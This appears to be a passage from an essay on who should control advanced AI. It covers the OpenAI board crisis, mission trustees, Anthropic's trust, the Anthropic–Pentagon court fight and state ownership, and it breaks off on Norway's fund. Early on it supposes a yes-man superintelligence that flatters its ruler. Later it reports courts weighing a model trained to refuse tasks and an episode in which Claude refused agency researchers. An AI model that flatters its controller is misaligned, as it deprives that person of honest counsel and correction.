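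cousin_it replies that people have usually suffered more when the gap in power was larger. King Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time, so his character alone can't explain the difference. Herd's answer is that Leopold wanted rubber, and a ruler with a superintelligence would have no need to exploit anyone. But, cousin_it says, the early United States did not need Native Americans' labour either, and that didn't protect them. A ruler who needed nobody might also prefer new creatures of his own design to the people he had inherited.

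They also disagree about the advice the ruler would get. Herd expects a superintelligence to be honest unless its owner tells it to flatter him, though he concedes in his longer essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, that people tend to avoid those who raise uncomfortable questions. cousin_it thinks rulers want yes-men and would choose a yes-man AI from the start. The ruler could then gradually come to think of other people as less real than himself, with nobody to correct him.

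One reader doubted that comfort improves people, and asked what would become of a three-year-old whose every wish an AI granted. The child would face no challenge unless he asked for one, and would probably not grow into the best version of himself. Another reader, commenting on Herd's essay, objected that a person who hurts others only when it brings him a small pleasure or profit is still a bad person, and that removing one motive leaves the rest. Herd replied that most powerful people have more empathy than sadism, and that this would be enough for a good future on average.

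Bendahan and colleagues' experiments suggest that security alone doesn't make people generous. The leaders were secure, because they were anonymous and their followers couldn't retaliate, but many still took more when they could. However, these leaders wanted the money, whereas Herd's ruler would already have everything money could buy. Herd's argument depends on abundance at least as much as on safety, and no experiment has tested what people do with unlimited wealth and no rivals. Even then, the ruler might want admiration, obedience or the triumph of his religion, which he could get only from other people.

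Herd accepts concentrated power mainly because he fears the alternative more. He argues that if many people had AI that could invent new weapons, defenders would have to succeed against every kind of attack. cousin_it thinks the defenders' technology would keep up, and points out that India's great famines ended once it became independent. Indian independence is a good example of the benefits of accountable government, though the country's farming and transport also changed, and famine relief is very different from defending against a new virus. Both would rather that nobody built an obedient superintelligence, or that a superintelligence followed human morality instead of one person's orders.

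Herd's higher estimate is that one likely ruler in ten would be horrible. If that is right, a test like the panel's could cut the risk to about 2.4 per cent, provided that 20 per cent of horrible candidates and 90 per cent of the others passed it. But someone who won a race to build superintelligence would already have the power, so nobody could make them take the test.

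## Do trustee structures hold when mission and money conflict?

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired chief executive Sam Altman against the wishes of the company's investors and most of its staff. The board had the legal power to do this, but within five days it agreed to reinstate him. The dispute is the hardest test so far of whether people with a duty to a mission can overrule people with money at stake.

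### OpenAI's five days

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Donations could not pay for the computing it wanted, so in 2019 it moved its work into a company that the nonprofit's directors controlled and that capped investors' profits. Microsoft eventually committed up to $13 billion. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) quote the warning that every investor received, which advised them to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation".

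On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. The four were the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. The board's chair, Greg Brockman, resigned in protest.

On Sunday, the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive, and told employees that removing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. On Monday, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed it. By Wednesday, Altman was chief executive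 again, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept his seat.

During the dispute, OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. That was probably a correct reading of the documents, because the directors appear to have had no duty to make money for anyone. But they also needed grounds for thinking that destroying the company would serve the mission. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have built much the same models at a company with no such mission.

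Press reports linked the dismissal to worries about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired to review the events, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, and that the old board had not acted over product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The episode is therefore good evidence about who could win a fight for control, but weaker on what happens when trustees try to stop a dangerous model.

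### Power without a legal right

The people who reversed the decision had no legal power to do so.

| Who | Legal power over the dismissal | What they could do in practice |
|---|---|---|
| The four directors | Enough to dismiss Altman | Little, without staff to run the company |
| Employees | None | Leave together |
| Microsoft | None, despite its 49 per cent stake | Hire the staff and give them computers |
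| Other investors | None | Campaign for Altman and hold back future money |

The employees and Microsoft needed each other. Seven hundred AI engineers need enormous computing power to continue their work, so their threat to leave would have been much weaker if no company with data centres had offered to take them all. Microsoft's offer would have mattered little if only twenty people had accepted it.

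TIME reports that many employees also owned a stake in OpenAI, which was then worth more than $80 billion. They therefore had a strong financial reason to oppose the directors, who depended on their work. They may also have sincerely trusted Altman, and the board gave them little reason to change their minds, because it announced a conclusion about his honesty without publishing an example.

A better-prepared board might have won. It could have collected its evidence and shown it to senior engineers, agreed on a successor who would stay, and spoken to Microsoft well before the announcement instead of minutes before. A company's charter doesn't list these steps, but trustees need to take them before they try to use their legal powers.

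Anthropic's trustees would face similar pressures. The company's employees own stock, and its suppliers Amazon and Google develop their own models, so either could offer jobs to staff who walked out. Now that the company is listed, everyone could also see the cost of a dispute in a falling share price within minutes.

### Who saved the nonprofit's control

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan for its nonprofit to give up control of the company but keep a large stake in it. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made some of its funding conditional on OpenAI replacing the capped-profit company with an ordinary for-profit one. The plan would have ended the control that the nonprofit's board, which by then included new directors, was supposed to use for the mission.

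The attorneys general of California and Delaware had authority over the nonprofit's assets, and in May 2025, after discussions with them, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring closed that October on the conditions described earlier. These conditions let the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. They also require a majority of the company's directors to be independent of its management.

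Investors gained very little power over the board. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any year if two-thirds of their votes support it, but the Foundation chooses the replacements. Fried and Reiter conclude that the Foundation's directors are about as free to override investors as their predecessors were in 2023.

They doubt that the directors will do so soon. Gioino (2026) writes in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Altman himself selected the current board. OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Fried told Gioino that he didn't think this mattered much, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety. He was more concerned that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general for looser terms if its structure made it hard to sell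 shares to the public.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on two state officials, who have many other charities to supervise. They can correct trustees, but they may also have other interests and push trustees away from their purpose. In 2002, the trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company planned to sell it. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale after protests from the town where Hershey is based. The trust existed to support a school, and the legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that abandoning the sale cost shareholders, including the trust, about $2.7 billion.

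### What the Musk trial decided

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued it in 2024. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves by turning a nonprofit into a business. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Former directors testified that Altman had misled them, Gioino reports.

After three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the jury unanimously rejected Musk's claims on 18 May because he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, as DW reports. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had missed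 the deadline was a question of fact, and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or whether Altman had misled the board. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors also did not reach the claim that Microsoft had helped with a breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival. The verdict therefore did not endorse OpenAI's restructuring or establish that the directors' testimony against Altman was true.

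A deadline of this kind makes a mission harder to enforce, because a company can move away from its mission in small steps over many years. A donor may be unable to show harm after the first step, but may miss the deadline by waiting for clear proof. The attorneys general avoided that problem in 2025 by setting conditions before the restructuring went ahead.

### Ben & Jerry's

The closest precedent for the bodies that guard AI companies' missions is the board of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give the subsidiary an eleven-seat board. Nine seats went to independent directors, who would choose their own successors and had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran the finances and operations.

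For about twenty years, the independent directors and Unilever kept their disagreements private. The directors say that in 2008 they objected to a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever gave way. If so, their objection protected jobs in a small town.

In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that selling its ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories was inconsistent with its values, and that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever opposed the decision. According to Fried and Reiter, the licensee could not have stopped selling only in the settlements, because Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers because of where they live. At least six American states told their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities, and politicians and investors attacked the company.

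Estimates of the cost vary widely. Fried and Reiter describe a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value over a very short period, while Gioino gives $20 billion to $26 billion over several months. Nobody knows how much of the fall the boycott caused, because Unilever also published disappointing results that July and upset shareholders in January 2022 with a failed bid for part of the drug company GSK.

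In June 2022, Unilever transferred the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel and the territories to the licensee, who had been about to lose his licence and could now sell the ice cream there indefinitely. The independent directors sued Unilever that summer, settled, and sued again in 2024.

Unilever then spun off its ice cream brands. In December 2025, the new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The former directors have asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

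### Too much power or too little?

Critics of mission guardians usually expect them to do too little, because investors, founders and employees with shares will wear them down. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much. A company can reward its directors for raising profits, but it has no comparable way of rewarding them for benefiting humanity, and if nobody can dismiss them either, a bad decision costs them little. "Ben & Jerry's risk" is their name for the danger that guardians will harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. They say this happened at Ben & Jerry's, where the ice cream stayed in Israel, and at OpenAI, where Altman stayed and the researchers most concerned about safety eventually left. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes.)

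The guardians' power did harm investors, but the damage to the mission is harder to explain that way. Ben & Jerry's directors failed because Unilever could give the business away over their objections, and OpenAI's directors failed because the staff could leave. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, describes Ben & Jerry's mission as exposed to an unchecked parent company. Fried and Reiter classify the company's directors as fully insulated from investors, but Magnum has removed them, at least for now, by changing the bylaws.

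I think both boards could start a fight but lacked the power to win it. That supports Fried and Reiter's warning to investors, but it doesn't show that weaker guardians would serve a mission better. At most, an investor override could have helped either mission by discouraging the directors from starting a fight they would lose.

Fried and Reiter favour a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of shareholders override the guardians, like the one Anthropic announced in 2023. Fried told Gioino that guardians who can be removed will still push the company in their direction but won't go too far.

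In the earlier example, delaying a release was well worth it for the world but left shareholders $40 billion worse off. If shareholders cared only about money, they would use their override to remove the trustees who ordered the delay. They would do the same to trustees who spent $40 billion on a private political cause, because their vote would depend on the size of the loss, whatever the reason for it.

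Fried and Reiter reply that investors would be unlikely to remove the trustees when humanity was really at risk, or would hold back for fear of public criticism or government action. That is plausible if everyone agrees about the danger. But in a dispute over a release, some experts would probably call the model safe, and investors would have a $40 billion incentive to believe them. Knowing this from the start, the trustees might choose directors agreeable to investors to avoid a confrontation, so the override could weaken the trust even if investors never used it.

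The strength of an override also depends on the majority it needs, which Anthropic did not disclose. When Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, the seven co-founders owned slightly less than 2 per cent of the company each, or about 13 per cent together. The founders alone could have blocked an override that needed 90 per cent of the shares, but they would have needed support from other shareholders to block one that needed 80 per cent.

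The listing may have changed the arrangement. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees together can now overrule the trust, Fried and Reiter's defence no longer applies, because outside investors don't hold the power to overrule it.

They also rely on very few cases. By their count, only three companies have ever combined outside investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. On their account, the two whose investors had no override, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, both went through a crisis. But if each had only a 50% chance of a crisis, both would have one a quarter of the time. Anthropic's calm record is also weak evidence that its override prevents crises, because its trust dates from 2023, and Ben & Jerry's went 21 years before its public break with Unilever.

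Gioino reports that Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, both left to start AI companies, and that neither installed guardians. Fried and Reiter expect few other founders to install them voluntarily. They add that guardians at one or two companies would achieve little, because rivals without guardians would pursue whatever products the guarded companies gave up.

### What Anthropic's trust has done

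According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust was meant to hold directors accountable for how they balance profit against the public good, mainly through its power to choose them. It has been slow to use that power. Under the company's charter, the trust could choose three of the board's five directors once Anthropic had raised $6 billion, or from May 2027 at the latest. Anthropic soon raised far more than that, but it did not announce a majority of trust-appointed directors until 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined the board, which by then had seven seats.

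Even that majority appears to have included one of the people the trust is supposed to oversee. Fried and Reiter list Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, among the trust's four directors at the time. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics who has followed the trust on an online forum, also thinks Anthropic was probably counting her as one of them.

The trust's majority ended after 38 days, when Jay Kreps, whom the trust had appointed earlier, left the board on 22 May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by stockholders. If Amodei was one of the trust's three, the trust had brought in only two of the six directors from outside. By October, the trust's directors were Narasimhan, Reed Hastings and the former White House official Chris Liddell, still one fewer than it was entitled to.

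The trust has also had vacancies among its own members. It began with five trustees, including Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher. In January 2026, two of the founding trustees left and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, joined (Anthropic, 2026), which left three of the five seats filled. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined later, leaving one seat empty.

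Kingston worries that the trustees now know more about foreign policy and economics than about losing control of an AI system. He also notes that Bernanke has endorsed a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, so the trustees may take the danger more seriously than their careers suggest. The directors they choose have similar backgrounds. According to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025), the trust's chair said the trust had picked Hastings for his leadership, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's effects on society. KSL reports that Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, and neither is an AI researcher.

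Apart from these appointments, the trust is not publicly known to have changed any decision at Anthropic. The trustees have not announced delaying a release or removing a director. Anthropic's safety policy used to require the board to consult the trust before changing it, so the trustees should have had a chance to comment in February 2026, when the company dropped its pledge to pause. Neither the trustees nor Anthropic has published what the trustees advised.

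This silence could mean that the trustees agree with the founders, win arguments in private, or are ignored. Ben & Jerry's directors also worked privately for two decades and, by their own account, saved a factory. The trustees' influence would be much easier to judge if they published their advice a year or so after giving it and said whether the company followed it.

### A larger sample from Denmark

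Denmark has more than a thousand foundations that own businesses. Some of the companies they control, such as the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, are among the country's largest. The foundations' boards usually choose their own members, and no individual owner profits from the foundation's holdings. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied these companies for about thirty years.

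*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), by Thomsen and Caspar Rose, compared foundation-owned companies listed on the Danish stock exchange with other listed Danish companies and found that they did no worse, judged by either their accounts or their share prices. If trustees without a personal stake were lazy or careless, the foundation-owned companies should have done badly. According to an often-quoted figure from Thomsen's work, about 60 per cent of foundation-owned companies survive for forty years, compared with about 10 per cent of other companies.

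The survival figures probably exaggerate how much foundation ownership helps companies last. Founders tend to give away companies that have already succeeded, while the ordinary companies they are compared with can include many that fail within a few years. For example, if half of all ordinary companies closed before the age at which founders usually set up a foundation, the 10 per cent that lasted forty years would be 20 per cent of those that reached that age. Foundation-owned companies would still survive much more often, but their founders may also have been more patient than most to begin with.

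Henry Hansmann and Thomsen avoided this problem in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021) by comparing more than a hundred foundation-owned companies with one another. Companies performed better when their foundation kept its distance from management, for instance by having fewer people on both boards. This is only a correlation, but it counts against OpenAI's arrangement, in which nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

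The Danish results are reassuring about trustees' competence, but they show less about what trustees do when the mission costs money. As Fried and Reiter point out, the Novo Nordisk Foundation exists to give the company a stable base and to fund medical research and other good causes, and both purposes depend on the company's profits. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk lost ground in the market for weight-loss drugs, the foundation forced out most of the company's outside directors. Its legal power worked, but it used that power to improve the business, whereas a trustee of an AI company may have to use hers to delay the company's most profitable product.

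An established brewer can also pay for most of its growth from its own profits, whereas AI companies have repeatedly had to raise billions from investors. Each round gives investors another chance to ask for changes to the company's structure, as SoftBank did at OpenAI.

Danish foundations also have a public supervisor, the Danish Business Authority, which can remove a board member who seriously neglects her duties. An AI trust could have a similar supervisor in place of an investor override. Investors who thought a trustee was pursuing a private political cause could ask the supervisor to remove her, and she could defend herself by showing that her decision served the trust's purpose. Investors could not have her removed just because a justified delay had cost them $40 billion.

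## Are governments more accountable controllers than companies?

A public supervisor like Denmark's is only as good as the government that runs it. Democratic governments answer to voters, courts and legislatures, so outsiders have more ways to challenge them than to challenge a company's founders. But governments can punish people in ways that companies can't. In 2026, the US government used that power against Anthropic in a dispute over who decides how the armed forces may use Claude.

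### Two limits on the military's use of Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms of use were looser than the public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and kill their targets without a human decision. The Pentagon accepted those terms when it gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

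That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons that kill on their own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not yet reliable enough to control such weapons. He also said existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. For example, an agency that lawfully holds scattered facts about millions of people could use AI to compile a file on each person.

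On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of Defense, now called the Department of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it did not, he would declare the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

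Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. In early March, he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

### Two laws and two rulings

In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down the first designation on 27 August. The law behind it concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system. She found that the government's entire rationale was a four-page memo, and that its lawyers had abandoned the memo's main claim, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after the military had installed it. Their remaining argument was that officials could not trust a company that had criticised them in the press. Yet the memo's author,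 Emil Michael, had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. The Pentagon could still buy AI from another supplier.

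The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law behind that designation covers manipulation of a product by "any person", and the majority held that training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulation. Judge Gregory Katsas did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), but he thought the statute made them irrelevant.

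| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Does a bad motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Failure to hear Anthropic first | Unlawful | Harmless |
| Result | Permanent injunction against the wider ban | Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own and its contractors' defence work |

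The two courts had much the same evidence. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce its limits technologically or see how the military used Claude. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the Washington majority worried Anthropic could enforce those limits in advance through training, so that a defence system might "fail to engage" when needed. Both could be right, because a refusal trained into a model does not depend on later access to it.

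But there was little evidence that this had happened to the military. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. In the incident Lin describes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The majority also cited a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Lin noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon Anthropic did not object to that use.

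Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by late November, and both rulings stand in the meantime. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon had planned to move all its classified work off Claude by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

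### Why a company should not overrule an elected government

An American who dislikes how the army uses AI can vote against the president, or for a Congress that will restrict him, but she cannot vote out Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. If autonomous weapons are too dangerous, the argument goes, elected lawmakers should ban them, and the ban should not depend on which company wins a contract.

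The argument applies even if Anthropic's limits are sensible. If Anthropic can restrict the military on grounds of conscience, so can every other supplier, and some will have worse reasons. A radar manufacturer with a large Chinese business might forbid the navy to use its equipment to defend Taiwan. The more a military depends on a product, the closer such terms come to a private veto over public policy. In Pettit's terms, citizens would then depend on the good will of a supplier they can't remove.

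Commanders also need to know what their equipment will do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon phone them to ask for an exception. That would be absurd during a missile attack, even if the person who answered had good judgment.

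On this view, an elected government should be the steward of military AI, with developers as suppliers and advisers. Independent trustees would have no better claim than founders, because nobody elected them either. But the argument covers only the government's own operations, such as how the army uses Claude. It doesn't justify letting the president decide which models Anthropic may sell to schools.

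Requiring that uses be "lawful" is also a weaker safeguard than the Pentagon's position requires, because in secret programmes the government's own lawyers usually decide first what the law allows. The National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk for years, with approval from a secret court. The public learned of it from a leak in 2013, and only in 2015 did an appeals court rule that Congress had never authorised it. Until the leak, voters did not know about the programme and so could not punish anyone for it.

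Hegseth, not Congress, chose the policy that Anthropic refused to accept. In a January memo, he ordered that every Pentagon AI contract permit "any lawful use". An elected president had appointed him, so the policy had some democratic authority, but considerably less than a law passed after public debate.

### Why a government should not punish a refusal

Declining to sell something is different from commanding an army. Anthropic's limits applied only to its own product, and it had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. A doctor can likewise refuse to take part in executions without abolishing the death penalty, since the state may look for someone else.

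A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can go elsewhere, but a government can also try to stop others from dealing with that supplier. According to evidence the government did not rebut, the wider ban would have cost Anthropic billions of dollars in total, including 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. If officials can impose such losses whenever a company says no, no company can honestly tell the government that a system is unsafe.

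Developers know their models' weaknesses better than most customers do, and they can warn a customer about those weaknesses without claiming authority over the customer. Amodei presented the limits partly as warnings about how Claude behaves. The surveillance limit is harder to defend as engineering advice because it also rests on a political judgement about what a government should be able to know.

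A refusal can also protect the public from its own government, as it did in 1991 when Russian special forces refused orders. If AI replaced people like them, developers' freedom to refuse would be one of the few checks left.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought Congress had aimed the law at threats such as foreign sabotage. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being officially designated a national security threat. Seventeen former officials have since warned the court that the ruling threatens all defence contractors, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (2026). Most advanced models are trained to refuse some tasks, so the ruling could also affect Anthropic's rivals.

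This view implies that no single body should have complete control of advanced AI. A developer should be free to withhold its own work without facing ruin, whoever the steward is. That counts against full nationalisation, because a minister can order the managers of a state laboratory to do what an independent company may refuse. But a right to refuse doesn't make Anthropic the public's steward, because it doesn't settle whether a company should release a dangerous model to everyone else.

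The principle also counts more clearly against some of the government's actions than others. Hegseth's boycott, which reached companies' civilian business, was a punishment. Keeping Claude out of weapons and the contracts that support them is closer to an ordinary customer's choice, even if the official label is unfair. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that contractors must remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

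As long as there are other suppliers, the government can respect Anthropic's refusal and still get the AI it wants. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many to choose from. But OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon can accept limits of this kind, at least on OpenAI's terms. If only one company could supply a system that the country needed to defend itself, its refusal would be a veto, and the argument for forcing it to sell would be much stronger.

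### Who made the government answer

Lin's court forced the government to give its reasons and imposed a consequence when they proved weak. It acted fairly quickly, issuing a preliminary injunction in March and a full ruling five months later. Nobody has used a comparable power to make Anthropic publish what its trustees advised when it dropped its pledge to pause.

The Washington court deferred more to the government. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the court refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war. Courts often defer on national security, where officials' mistakes can be especially dangerous.

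Congress did less. Hegseth notified its committees, as the law required, but he did not say in his letters what milder measures the Pentagon had considered. Losing in California did not visibly chasten the officials involved, either. The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic would not allow weapons development, although RedState reports that the company had allowed it.

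### The stakes in Intel and U.S. Steel

In August 2025, the Trump administration converted about $8.9 billion in chipmaking subsidies into a stake of roughly 10 per cent in Intel. It took no board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on nearly everything. It also received an option to buy another 5 per cent, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its business making chips for other companies.

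That gives the government almost no formal control, but it has other ways to put pressure on Intel. About two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. He relented after the two men met. The president also controls tariffs and export licences, so he can influence the company without winning a shareholders' vote.

The government's power over U.S. Steel is much more direct. In June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company, the government obtained a single "golden share" with no claim on profits. The share lets it appoint a director and veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, sending jobs abroad, cutting promised investment or, with some exceptions, closing plants. While Trump is president, he or someone he designates holds the vetoes, and afterwards they pass to the Treasury and Commerce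 departments.

The administration used this power within three months. U.S. Steel planned to stop sending steel slabs to its mill in Granite City, Illinois, which employed about 800 people. The Wall Street Journal reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company's chief executive that Trump would block the plan. The company then dropped it.

The government could use a similar share in an AI company to stop a dangerous release just as fast. But Lutnick did not have to publish a reason, and nothing required the administration to treat a mill in another state the same way. The president could use such a share to reward a region he needed to win, or a company that had praised him.

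Congress had voted for Intel's subsidies but not for a shareholding, and it did not vote on the golden share either. Several senators, including the Republicans Rand Paul and Thom Tillis, criticised the Intel deal. Congress could have used its control of the budget to impose conditions on both arrangements, but by the end of 2025 it had changed neither.

### Special management shares in China

The Chinese state has obtained similar rights through *special management shares*, stakes of about 1 per cent that carry disproportionate powers. In 2021, an entity owned by state bodies, including a fund set up by the internet regulator, bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its directors. A related state entity had already bought 1 per cent of a subsidiary of Weibo, the social media company. According to Weibo's US filings, that entity can appoint a director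 and veto certain decisions about content and future fundraising.

State investors have since taken small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent, which, like ByteDance, develop advanced AI models. But most of the documented stakes are in businesses that run media platforms. They are good evidence of state control over what people can publish, but weak evidence that officials direct how models are trained.

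The Chinese state can do more with its ordinary powers. In 2020, regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. Ma then disappeared from public view for almost three months. In 2021, regulators removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores shortly after it listed in New York, and a year later they fined it about $1.2 billion. Communist Party branches inside private companies give the party another source of information and influence.

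This makes Chinese companies highly accountable to the state, which may help if a developer is about to act recklessly. It doesn't make the state accountable to anyone outside the party. The party often disciplines officials who abuse their power, but it also supervises the courts, and China's legislature has never voted down a government bill. Anthropic, by contrast, sued the Pentagon, won one of its two cases, and sold shares to the public while its chief executive kept disagreeing with the US government.

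### How state-owned companies perform

Outright state ownership should in theory make a company easier for the public to direct. William Megginson and Jeffry Netter reviewed decades of research in *From State to Market* (2001) and concluded that private companies are more efficient and profitable than comparable state-owned ones, and that companies usually perform better after privatisation. Politicians often want a state company to protect jobs or keep prices low, and taxpayers may rescue it if it fails, so its managers have less reason to control costs.

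Competition can narrow the gap between state-owned and private firms. In a 1980 study, Douglas Caves and Laurits Christensen compared Canada's two national railways, one state-owned and one private. The two competed for the same freight, and the state railway was no less productive. A single national AI laboratory would have no domestic rival.

The kind of state matters too. The International Monetary Fund reported in 2020 that, across 109 countries, workers at state-owned companies were on average about a third less productive than those at private ones. State-owned companies in the countries perceived as least corrupt were more than three times as productive as those in the most corrupt. Part of that difference comes from wealth, since less corrupt countries tend to be richer and have better-equipped workers.

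However, efficiency isn't the main thing to want from whoever controls a dangerous technology. *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), by Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, uses prisons to explain when private efficiency does harm. A private operator keeps whatever it saves, so it will hire cheaper, less experienced guards if the contract doesn't forbid it. A public manager has less reason to do this because they gain little from the saving. The same reasoning suggests that private developers will spend too little on safety work that no contract or law specifies.

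But public owners don't reliably obey safety rules either. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) compared American power plants, hospitals and water utilities. Those owned by governments broke clean air and drinking water laws more often than private ones, and regulators were less likely to penalise them. Fining a town's water utility takes money from the town's residents, and its mayor may have powerful political allies. A regulator who found a fault in a government AI laboratory would have to confront officials who work for the same government.

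### Norway's fund

Norway has found a way to give the public income from companies while limiting what politicians can do with the shares. The government puts its oil revenue into a fund, which now owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares and is worth around $2 trillion. Several rules keep it at a distance from politics:

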